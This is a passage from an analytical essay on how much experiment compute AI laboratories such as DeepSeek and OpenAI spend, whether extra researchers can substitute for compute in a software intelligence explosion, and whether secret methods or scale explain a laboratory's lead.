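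Barnett's figure for DeepSeekMoE is also close to the total compute of the mixture-of-experts runs alone, so it seems to exclude the two dense models used for comparison. Training those two models on the same text takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek already had dense models of both sizes from earlier work, so it may not have needed to train them again, but a newcomer would need to train both.

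Nearly all other research compute is missing from the published figures. DeepSeek must have tested ways to filter and mix its data, searched for good learning rates and tried ideas that it never published. V2's entire training run could also count as research for V3 if we regard it as a full-scale test of latent attention and DeepSeekMoE. The total could easily exceed the compute of the final run, but we can't tell from the published figures.

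On the other hand, DeepSeek may have used more compute than it needed. The larger pair of runs accounts for 78 percent of the compute in the multi-token prediction experiments, and its results mostly agreed with those of the smaller pair. A poorer laboratory could have skipped the larger pair and accepted more risk. Methods also remain useful after the first model. DeepSeek (2026) used multi-token prediction unchanged in its V4 models, on the grounds that V3 had already validated it.

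### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek had at least the V3 cluster, whose 2,048 chips provide 17.9 million GPU-hours a year, more than six times what V3's official training took. At V3's rate, experiments for the five innovations in the table would have occupied the cluster for nine days. Experiments totalling three times the compute of the final run would have taken less than six months. DeepSeek also had other hardware, since Dai and colleagues used clusters of both A100s and H800s.

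A cluster of this size could therefore have supported far more research than DeepSeek has described, but we don't know how much of its time went to experiments. The company also needed chips to serve users and train other models. The $5.576 million in rent excludes hardware purchases and salaries, so it is a poor guide to the company's budget.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, including the pretraining of V3, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. It doesn't estimate DeepSeek's total research compute. It also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. By its figures, junior researchers earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower pay makes a research programme cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the compute the programme needs.

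### Problems that appeared at larger scale

In 2026, DeepSeek presented two models with longer context windows, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's pretraining compute. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

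Both V4 models use a new form of sparse attention that builds on the one in their predecessor, V3.2. Some layers merge the stored information for every four tokens into one entry, then select the most relevant entries. In V4-Pro, each token attends to 1,024 of the 250,000 entries from a million-token text. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the resulting entries. All of these layers also keep the most recent 128 tokens in full. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's compute to generate a token and 10 percent of its storage for keys and values. The saving depends mainly on text length, so a test with short texts would miss most of it, regardless of model size.

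The V4 models also change how information passes between layers. Each layer of an ordinary Transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers. Hyper-connections, an idea DeepSeek took from other researchers, keep several such lists and mix them using a table of weights that the model learns. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers with these connections. If every layer amplified the numbers by 10 percent, they would grow more than 300-fold over V4-Pro's 61 layers. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the table to have no negative entries and each row and column to add up to one, so the mixing can't amplify the lists as a whole. A shallow test model might have shown the benefit of the original idea without revealing the instability.

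Another problem arose in the full-size runs. DeepSeek had been able to recover from any loss spikes while training V3, but the V4 models became unstable, and returning to an earlier saved state only delayed the next spike. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It limited some of these values to between -10 and 10, and had the router use slightly older parameters for a while after each spike. Both measures worked, though DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why. The full-size runs thus gave DeepSeek information that its earlier tests had not.

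V4-Flash gives a rough idea of what two years of such work achieved. Its base model outscored V3.2's on 17 of 24 benchmarks, although it used about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3 alone. It did worse on some harder tasks, scoring 57.4 against 60.5 on the MATH benchmark. V4-Flash also trained on more than twice as much text as V3, and DeepSeek credits better data as well as architecture and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one innovation contributed.

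### Was scarce compute enough?

DeepSeek's record is good evidence that a laboratory can find and validate valuable methods with much less than frontier compute. The largest run in the table of tests used about 0.3 percent of the compute that Epoch AI guesses for o1. Josephson argues that the innovations that mattered most to V3 work best at scale. DeepSeek's tests support this, since the advantage of DeepSeekMoE probably grew with size. They give less support to the idea that such methods look unpromising in small runs, because DeepSeekMoE was ahead at 2 × 10^20 FLOP and simple arithmetic predicts how much memory latent attention saves.

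At V3's rate, a university group with eight H800s could train one of the 2-billion-parameter models in less than a day. One 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE run would take the group almost five months, and the full set of multi-token prediction experiments would take two years. The group could have had the ideas and tested some of them, but it could not have gathered the evidence that DeepSeek had before committing to V3.

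DeepSeek also benefited from other groups' research. Twelve of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from elsewhere, and their published experiments used about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the experiments for DeepSeek's own five. Meta's work on multi-token prediction accounts for most of that compute and used more than twice as much as DeepSeek's follow-up. The V4 models adopted Muon after other researchers had shown how to use it in large models. The compute behind DeepSeek's methods is therefore at least double the amount used in its own experiments, even without counting failed experiments at DeepSeek or elsewhere.

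These methods also did not close the gap to the frontier. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best models by three to six months. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with little compute has reasons to be inventive, since it has more to gain from risky ideas and less to lose if a training run fails. But richer laboratories can run more experiments and copy what DeepSeek publishes. Epoch AI doubts that better methods can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

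DeepSeek's experience with V4 suggests that validation needs more compute as the final run gets larger. Tests at 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP were enough for V3, which trained smoothly at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The V4 run was three times larger than V3's and became unstable despite whatever tests DeepSeek had run beforehand, so DeepSeek had to find a remedy during the run.

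## How large laboratories spend experiment compute, and whether researchers can replace it

DeepSeek hasn't published its total research compute, but investor documents and stock-market filings from other companies give a rough idea of what experiments cost. At the three companies with usable figures, final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of the money spent on compute for research and development (R&D). Economists have used data like these to ask whether a laboratory with more researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

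### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used. According to documents it showed investors that September, it expected to spend $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research. The research figure is too low because OpenAI spread the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed two years, which would make the full amount $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

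Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the middles of these ranges gives about $400 million. The estimated total for all the final runs was just under $500 million, or 9.6 percent of R&D compute.

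The guess about accounting has little effect on the share, which falls to 8 percent if OpenAI spread its research costs over three years and rises to 12 percent if it didn't spread them at all. A more important caveat is that the other 90 percent includes spending on things besides experiments, such as generating synthetic text and training models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI's own figure for training is about six times Epoch AI's estimate for final runs, so much of what the company calls training must be something other than final runs.

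Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, warn that money is also a poor measure of FLOP. Engineers keep chips busy during a final run, but chips used for other R&D sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs or wait between runs. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. If that compute was half as efficient, it performed about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the final runs.

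### Other companies and later years

Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

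A company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have already tested, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the research behind them.

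No comparable breakdown exists for OpenAI's later spending. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. Zitron (2026) obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, gives the R&D total from these accounts as $19.18 billion for 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, a major supplier of OpenAI's computing. That total includes costs other than compute and does not separate final runs from experiments.

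Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, but calls these figures somewhat speculative. Their $6.8 billion sum is close to the $7.3 billion in total computing costs that the Wall Street Journal reported from Anthropic's draft prospectus, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The filing doesn't break this down further, so final training runs could be a small or large part of the $5.93 billion.

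### How a method moves from small tests to a large run

Large laboratories describe their testing only in outline, but they usually try a new method in a series of increasingly large training runs. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP using the steeper method from the invented example at the start. Researchers first train models with this method at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and get losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.25. They already have a curve for the old method, which gives 2.81, 2.60 and 2.44 at the same budgets. They fit a second curve to the new results, use it to predict a loss of 2.05 at 10^24 FLOP, then train one model with that budget to check the prediction.

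The researchers don't need to train the old method at 10^24 FLOP, because its curve already predicts a loss of 2.20. If the new model ends at 2.12, the new method still beats the old one, but the old one would need only ten times the compute to match it, rather than the hundred times the small runs implied. The researchers then have to work out whether the new method's curve is really bending or they chose poor settings for the large model.

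In this example, the three small runs together use about 1 percent of the compute of the large test. The laboratory could put about ninety ideas through the small runs with the compute needed for one large test, so most of the compute goes to checking ideas that have already done well. If its experiment compute equals 4.7 final runs, as in the calculation for OpenAI, it could run at most 470 tests that each use a hundredth of the final run's compute, or 47 that each use a tenth.

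There are few public figures on the size of the last test. DeepSeek's largest published test for V3 used about a thirtieth of the final run's compute. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from runs with no more than a thousandth of the compute, but predicting the performance of one settled recipe is easier than choosing between two. A reasonable guess, which relies heavily on DeepSeek's figure, is that the last test of a major change usually takes between 1 and 10 percent of the final run's compute, while minor changes need only much smaller tests.

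Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the same trade-off in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said every pretraining team has to divide its compute between research and "scaling the last best thing that you landed on". He thought a team had to keep doing large runs because some methods that work in small models stop following their scaling curve in large ones. A team that ran only small experiments could keep improving its small models while moving away from methods that would work at scale.

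Douglas also said that launching experiments is easy but working out what went wrong is hard. More compute doesn't solve that problem, so researchers and compute can't easily replace each other in at least some of the work.

### When researchers multiply and compute does not

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory with plenty of one can get by with little of the other. When the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress.

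The number matters for the argument about a software intelligence explosion, where research labour would multiply but chips would not. The standard formula is

speed = (w·K^ρ + (1 - w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 - 1/σ

where K is research compute and L is research labour, both relative to today's amounts, σ is the elasticity, and w is the weight of compute. The table shows how much faster progress becomes with fixed compute and equal weights.

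| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when the number of researchers grows tenfold and an enormous one when it grows a thousandfold. Economists' estimates for other kinds of work are mostly below 1. Oberfield and Raval (2014) found 0.7 for American manufacturing, and Forethought cites a range of estimates that corresponds to about 0.45 to 0.87. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so two economists tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies.

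### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025) gathered data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024, or 25 company-years in all. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest combination of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. This implies

log(K/L) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of compute)

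so the elasticity is the slope that relates compute per employee to the relative price of employees. They estimated it at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then replaced total compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could pay for. Each costs the price of a FLOP multiplied by the size of a frontier training run. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to -0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but with a standard error of 0.30 the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

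A hypothetical case shows why the estimated elasticity of substitution depends on whether compute is measured in FLOPs or in frontier-sized experiments. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP halves, and laboratories respond by using six times as much compute per researcher. Measured in FLOPs, this implies an elasticity of about 2.6. Now suppose frontier runs also grow sixfold. Each researcher still has the same number of frontier-sized experiments, although the price of each has tripled. Laboratories have paid the higher price instead of replacing experiments with people, which implies an elasticity of zero.

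Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version. They argue that if total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. They conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck but say the evidence changed their views only a little.

This caution is warranted because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They instead took OpenAI's reported ratio of research to training spending in 2024, $1 billion to $3 billion, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could afford never changed, although the second version depends on measuring that number. Epoch AI's breakdown gives a very different ratio for 2024, with about nine times as much spent on other R&D as on final runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the slopes, but a change over the years would,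 and OpenAI's ratio probably rose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The headcounts also include sales and office staff, and many of the wages are guesses. One critic doubted that the companies were choosing freely at market prices, since some of their compute came through investment deals and fast-growing companies struggle to train new staff. Another weakness of the first estimate is that better algorithms make an experiment of a given quality cheaper, so compute for research has become cheaper than the rental price of chips indicates.

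### Have near-frontier experiments become rarer?

The second version assumes that research depends on near-frontier experiments. In Forethought's 2025 essay, Tom Davidson counters that such experiments became rarer worldwide while progress apparently didn't slow. He also points out that better algorithms allow more experiments at a given level of capability, even with a fixed number of chips.

One counterargument is that the relevant supply is a laboratory's own compute, which has grown along with its training runs. A company whose models went from costing $1 million to $100 million each could, at every stage, have spent an extra 50 percent to run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. Somebody suggested in reply, without confidence, that OpenAI's largest runs used far less than a tenth of its compute in 2015 and use a larger share now.

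Recent data support the counterargument, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth in Gundlach and colleagues' data, the training compute of notable models would rise about 18-fold over the same period. OpenAI could therefore have run roughly the same number of near-frontier experiments if research had kept the same share of its compute. That share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, so research compute probably grew about threefold that year, while total capacity grew more than fourfold. But OpenAI's largest training run didn't grow in 2025, which left room for more experiments of a given size relative to that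 run.

Both sides' numbers can be right, because the leading laboratories have been taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. Each laboratory could therefore maintain its experiments while the world as a whole could run fewer. Their share can't keep growing indefinitely, and once they use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does.

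That weakens the historical argument considerably. Steady progress at a few laboratories that ran a steady number of large experiments doesn't show that the laboratories could have made the same progress without those experiments.

### How much compute matters to begin with

Much of this debate concerns the elasticity, but the table above also assumes that compute and researchers have equal weight today. A critic of Forethought's essay objected that nobody has justified this assumption. If compute already limits progress, extra researchers help much less, whatever the elasticity.

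One can estimate the weight from budgets, because in the standard model a laboratory that divides its money well spends on each input in proportion to its weight. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. One can also estimate the weight from guesses about the effect of extra compute. Douglas thought that ten times the compute might make Google's Gemini programme five times faster. The critic who questioned the market prices guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. The table converts each estimate into a maximum speed-up from unlimited researchers, using an elasticity of 0.83.

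| Basis for the weight | Weight of compute | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's guess about Anthropic | 0.29 | about 500 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 32 |
| OpenAI's salaries and the $1 billion it reported for research compute | 0.59 | 14 |
| Douglas's guess about Gemini | 0.75 | 4 |
| OpenAI's salaries and all R&D compute outside final runs | 0.87 | 2 |

None of these weights is reliable. OpenAI's salary figure may leave out stock awards, which would make the weight of compute too high in both rows that use it, and the bottom row counts synthetic data and unreleased models as experiments. But the maximum varies more than 200-fold across the table even though the elasticity stays the same. Knowing how laboratories spend their experiment compute therefore matters at least as much as a better estimate of how easily researchers can replace it.

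Forethought instead starts from the maximum speed-up and derives the elasticity. It considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. With equal weights, a maximum of 30 or more implies an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The essay adds that economists' estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey it cites, eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at the company.

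The critic's other objection supports the essay. The formula treats both inputs alike, so with a low elasticity, replacing an abacus with modern chips would also make AI research only a few times faster. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and nobody believes it had so little effect. The formula can't be trusted across such a range, though it may describe small changes well enough. Forethought itself estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

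Researchers can replace compute more directly by learning more from each small run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, the same compute is enough for a thousand useful experiments instead of one. A fixed factor of a thousand doesn't change their estimate of the elasticity, but better researchers might raise the factor. Porian and colleagues did something like this when they replaced most of the compute behind the Chinchilla rule with careful tuning. Better rules for scaling Muon's settings also made small models a better guide to larger ones.

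These successes involved curves that stayed smooth once researchers had removed the mistakes. Better analysis of small runs is much less likely to reveal a problem that occurs only in large models, such as the loss spikes in DeepSeek's V4 runs. Researchers can therefore probably replace more compute for some kinds of method than for others, and a single elasticity for all AI research would hide that difference.

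## Secret methods and scale as joint causes of a lead

A laboratory with a lot of compute can test more methods in bigger runs, and it may also gain more from the methods that work. Yet people explaining why a closed laboratory leads tend to credit only its secret methods or only its scale.

Amodei emphasized the role of secret methods at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, he said that spies were almost certainly targeting American AI companies and that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". If so, a rival could close much of a lead by stealing a single file.

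Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period, to GPT-4.5, the best at the end. They estimate that this growth alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

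The study found that developers differ more in how efficiently they train smaller models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of each FLOP as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. DeepSeek has a record of inventing efficient methods, so its ranking far below Microsoft suggests that the figures also measure something else. The study's definition of "secret sauce" covers much more than a few lines of code, including good data and learning from a larger model.

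### The argument for a joint cause

Someone who thinks that secrets and scale reinforce each other can argue as follows:

1. Some methods multiply the value of compute by more in large training runs than in small ones.
2. Developers can confirm some of these methods only in large runs.
3. A laboratory with more compute therefore learns of methods that its rivals can't confirm, and gets more out of them than its rivals would.

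On this view, compute leads to secret methods and makes them more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues draw similar conclusions from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and expect limits on compute to make such methods both harder to discover and less useful. The argument also depends on the laboratory being able to keep a method secret long enough to matter.

A secret that cuts costs by the same percentage at every scale still saves more money for a large laboratory, which spends more to begin with. Amodei's $100 million figure may reflect only this difference in spending. The stronger claim, made above, is that the percentage saving is also greater for a large laboratory.

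### An invented example

Suppose a leader has 100 times as much training compute as a follower, and also has a secret method. The method multiplies the value of compute by 2 at the follower's budget and by 8 at the leader's. The table shows how much compute the ordinary method would need for the same result, in units of the follower's budget.

| Budget | With the ordinary method | With the secret method |
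|---|---|---|
| Follower's | 1 | 2 |
| Leader's | 100 | 800 |

We can correctly divide the leader's 800-fold lead between method and scale in two ways. If we credit the method first, it takes the follower from 1 to 2, and moving to the leader's budget accounts for the remaining factor of 400. If we credit scale first, the larger budget takes the follower from 1 to 100, and the method accounts for the remaining factor of 8.

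The method alone would give the follower a factor of 2, and the extra compute alone would give it a factor of 100, which multiply to only 200. The other factor of 4 comes from the interaction between them, which a developer gets only by having both. The numbers don't show whether the method or the compute should get the credit for that factor.

We can still divide the lead by a rule, such as the Shapley rule from game theory, which averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders. It gives a factor of 4 to the method and 200 to compute. The rule treats the two causes alike, but it is a convention, and no experiment could show that 4 is right and that 2 and 8 are wrong. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of the lead is 90 percent if the method comes first, 69 percent if compute comes first, and 79 percent under the Shapley rule.

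Mertens and colleagues also use a Shapley calculation to divide up the variation in scores, but their model has one fixed multiplier per developer and no term for the interaction. If the leader in the example trained models at both budgets, its results would improve 400-fold between them, and a model with a fixed multiplier would tend to attribute all of that improvement to compute. A finding that scale explains 90 percent of a lead is therefore compatible with a secret method that multiplies the leader's compute by eight. The real data mix many developers and methods, so we don't know how much this affects the published figure.

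The ambiguity disappears if the method is scale-invariant. If it doubles the value of compute at every budget, the lead is 200-fold, with a factor of 2 due to the method and a factor of 100 due to scale, whichever is counted first.

An interaction of 4 over a hundredfold increase in compute is within the range of the measured cases. Over the same increase, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows almost sixfold according to the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and the gain from mixture of experts grows about 1.6-fold according to the formula from Tian and colleagues.

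Forecasters often combine methods and scale into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that this measure leaves out scale-dependence but treats it as a useful simplification. The measure is less useful for working out how a follower could catch up, because an 800-fold lead can come from many combinations of methods and chips.

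### What a leak or more chips would give the follower

The next table shows how the leader's 800-fold lead would change if the follower obtained the method, more compute, or both. It assumes that the method's gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, which fits the gains of 2 and 8 above.

| Follower's compute | Leader's lead if the method stays secret | Leader's lead after a leak |
|---|---|---|
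| 1 | 800 | 400 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 8 | 1 |

A leak alone halves the lead. Giving the follower a hundred times as many chips, but not the method, would shrink the lead from a factor of 800 to a factor of 8. Once the follower has those chips, a leak is worth a factor of 8 and removes the rest of the lead. A leaked method therefore becomes more valuable as the follower buys chips, unless a better method replaces it first.

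*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about theft. It says a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it, although a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. In the example, a rival with the leader's compute would gain four times as much from the method as the follower would.

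They also warn that leaks could save an adversary years of work, and cite the eight-month halving time. If much of that progress depends on scale, a thief with little compute would gain less than that figure implies, at least until the thief obtains more compute.

### Do secret methods gain more at scale?

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose measured gains grow most steeply with scale, are both public. They show that some methods help more at larger scale, but the secret methods inside closed laboratories may not work this way.

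A secret method could equally be a strict data filter, which helps less at large scale because large runs exhaust the good text. Suppose we reverse the gains in the example, so that the method is worth a factor of 8 to the follower and 2 to the leader. The lead is then 200-fold, and a leak cuts it to 25-fold. Here the small rival gains most from stealing the secret.

Mertens and colleagues offer two weak pieces of evidence against steep gains in recent years. If newer shared methods worked better at scale, the benefit of extra compute should have grown during the period, but they found no statistically significant change. They also found that developers of larger models tended to have smaller efficiency advantages, though this result was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The period was short, and nearly every model in it was already a Transformer, so neither result is much evidence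 about the next change as large as the move to Transformers.

### Does confirming them take large runs?

Methods can help more at scale even if nobody needs large runs to confirm that they work. In the example, suppose both laboratories try the method at 1 percent and 10 percent of their own budgets. The leader measures gains of 2x and 4x. The follower measures 0.5x and 1x, so the method looks harmful in the follower's smaller test and useless in the larger one.

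A follower that judges the method by single results will drop it. But if it notices that the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, it can predict a gain of 2 at its own full budget and 8 at the leader's. If such predictions are reliable, as they were for mixture of experts over a moderate range, compute makes the method more valuable but doesn't explain why only the leader has it. Somebody there might simply have thought of it first.

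The opposite error is also common. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory near the frontier has to find out which of its ideas will fail this way, and what it learns can be a valuable secret. But a follower with a hundredth of the compute has less use for that secret, because it only needs to know that a method works at its own budget.

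The same essay suggests that training GPT-2 to reason, or training it on human feedback, would probably have been a waste of time, although the ideas could have come from work at that scale. This supports the view that large runs are sometimes necessary for validation. But Barnett found that many of the innovations he catalogued took little compute to develop, and Porian and colleagues showed that careful small runs would have been enough for the Chinchilla correction. Some methods probably need large runs, but this may not be true of most of the valuable ones.

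Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It accepts that they may not have needed much compute to come up with these ideas. Rich companies also hire more of the best researchers, so we can't tell from their record how much of their success came from compute.

### Would rivals find the method anyway?

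Scale can also make secrets harder to keep. Forethought supposes that nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible first attempt would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold instead of the full 1,000-fold, so somebody would almost certainly notice the improvement.

In the invented example, suppose that a rival finds the method by chance but loses three quarters of the gain through bad implementation. The remaining gain is 2 at the leader's budget, which is hard to miss, but 0.5 at the follower's, so the follower will probably abandon the idea. Rivals with as much compute as the leader are therefore the most likely to find the method independently, and they would also gain the most from stealing it. Secrecy may add little to the leader's advantage over these rivals unless the leader is well ahead of them in time.

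A follower may not need to do the large test, because the leader's product can show that an approach works. According to Epoch AI, several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. The Epoch AI author has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic had one within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

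Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half the compute to train.

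Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can easily see that a model reasons before it answers, but that a subtle training trick may leave no trace. They add that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Even after rivals work out a method, they need time to train a new model, and the leader can move further ahead in the meantime.

Epoch AI suggests that scarce compute pushes laboratories towards risky ideas that laboratories with more compute avoid. If so, scarcity can also lead to secret methods, and the link between compute and discovery is weaker than the argument for a joint cause assumes.

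But a small inventor may gain less from its method than its rivals would if they had it. If the follower in the example invents the method and the leader doesn't have it, the leader is 50-fold ahead, measured by the compute that the ordinary method would need. If the follower publishes the method, the lead grows to 400-fold. If Josephson is right about DeepSeek's innovations, richer laboratories could have gained more from its papers than DeepSeek gained from the innovations themselves.

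### Evidence that would favour each explanation

If secret methods are the main cause of a lead, laboratories with equal compute should produce models of different quality for years, and a leak of those methods should close most of the gap even if the recipient gets no new chips. If scale is the main cause, a follower that buys enough chips should catch up without learning the leader's methods, and the leader's models should be no better than anyone else's at equal compute.

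If secret methods give larger gains at larger scale, the leader's advantage at equal compute should widen as the compute budget grows. For example, its models might be only slightly better than a rival's at 10^23 FLOP but much better at 10^26. Leaking the methods should also help recipients with a lot of compute more than those with little.

To find out whether large runs lead to secret methods, researchers would need to know how laboratories discovered those methods. They could test whether well-tuned small runs would have identified methods that companies kept secret and later published. If small runs usually succeed, the companies' compute mattered mainly for using the methods. If a laboratory cut its large experiments and then found fewer methods that worked in its final runs, that would be some evidence that large experiments help with discovery, although other changes at the laboratory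 could have the same effect.

Researchers could check whether a developer's advantage grows with scale by letting each developer's multiplier vary with compute in a statistical model like the one Mertens and colleagues used. They would need several small and large AI models from each developer, all with known training compute. Companies rarely disclose training compute for their largest models, and Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates of model size and training text for many of them. Even a good fit would not separate the effects of methods and data unless the companies disclosed their training data.
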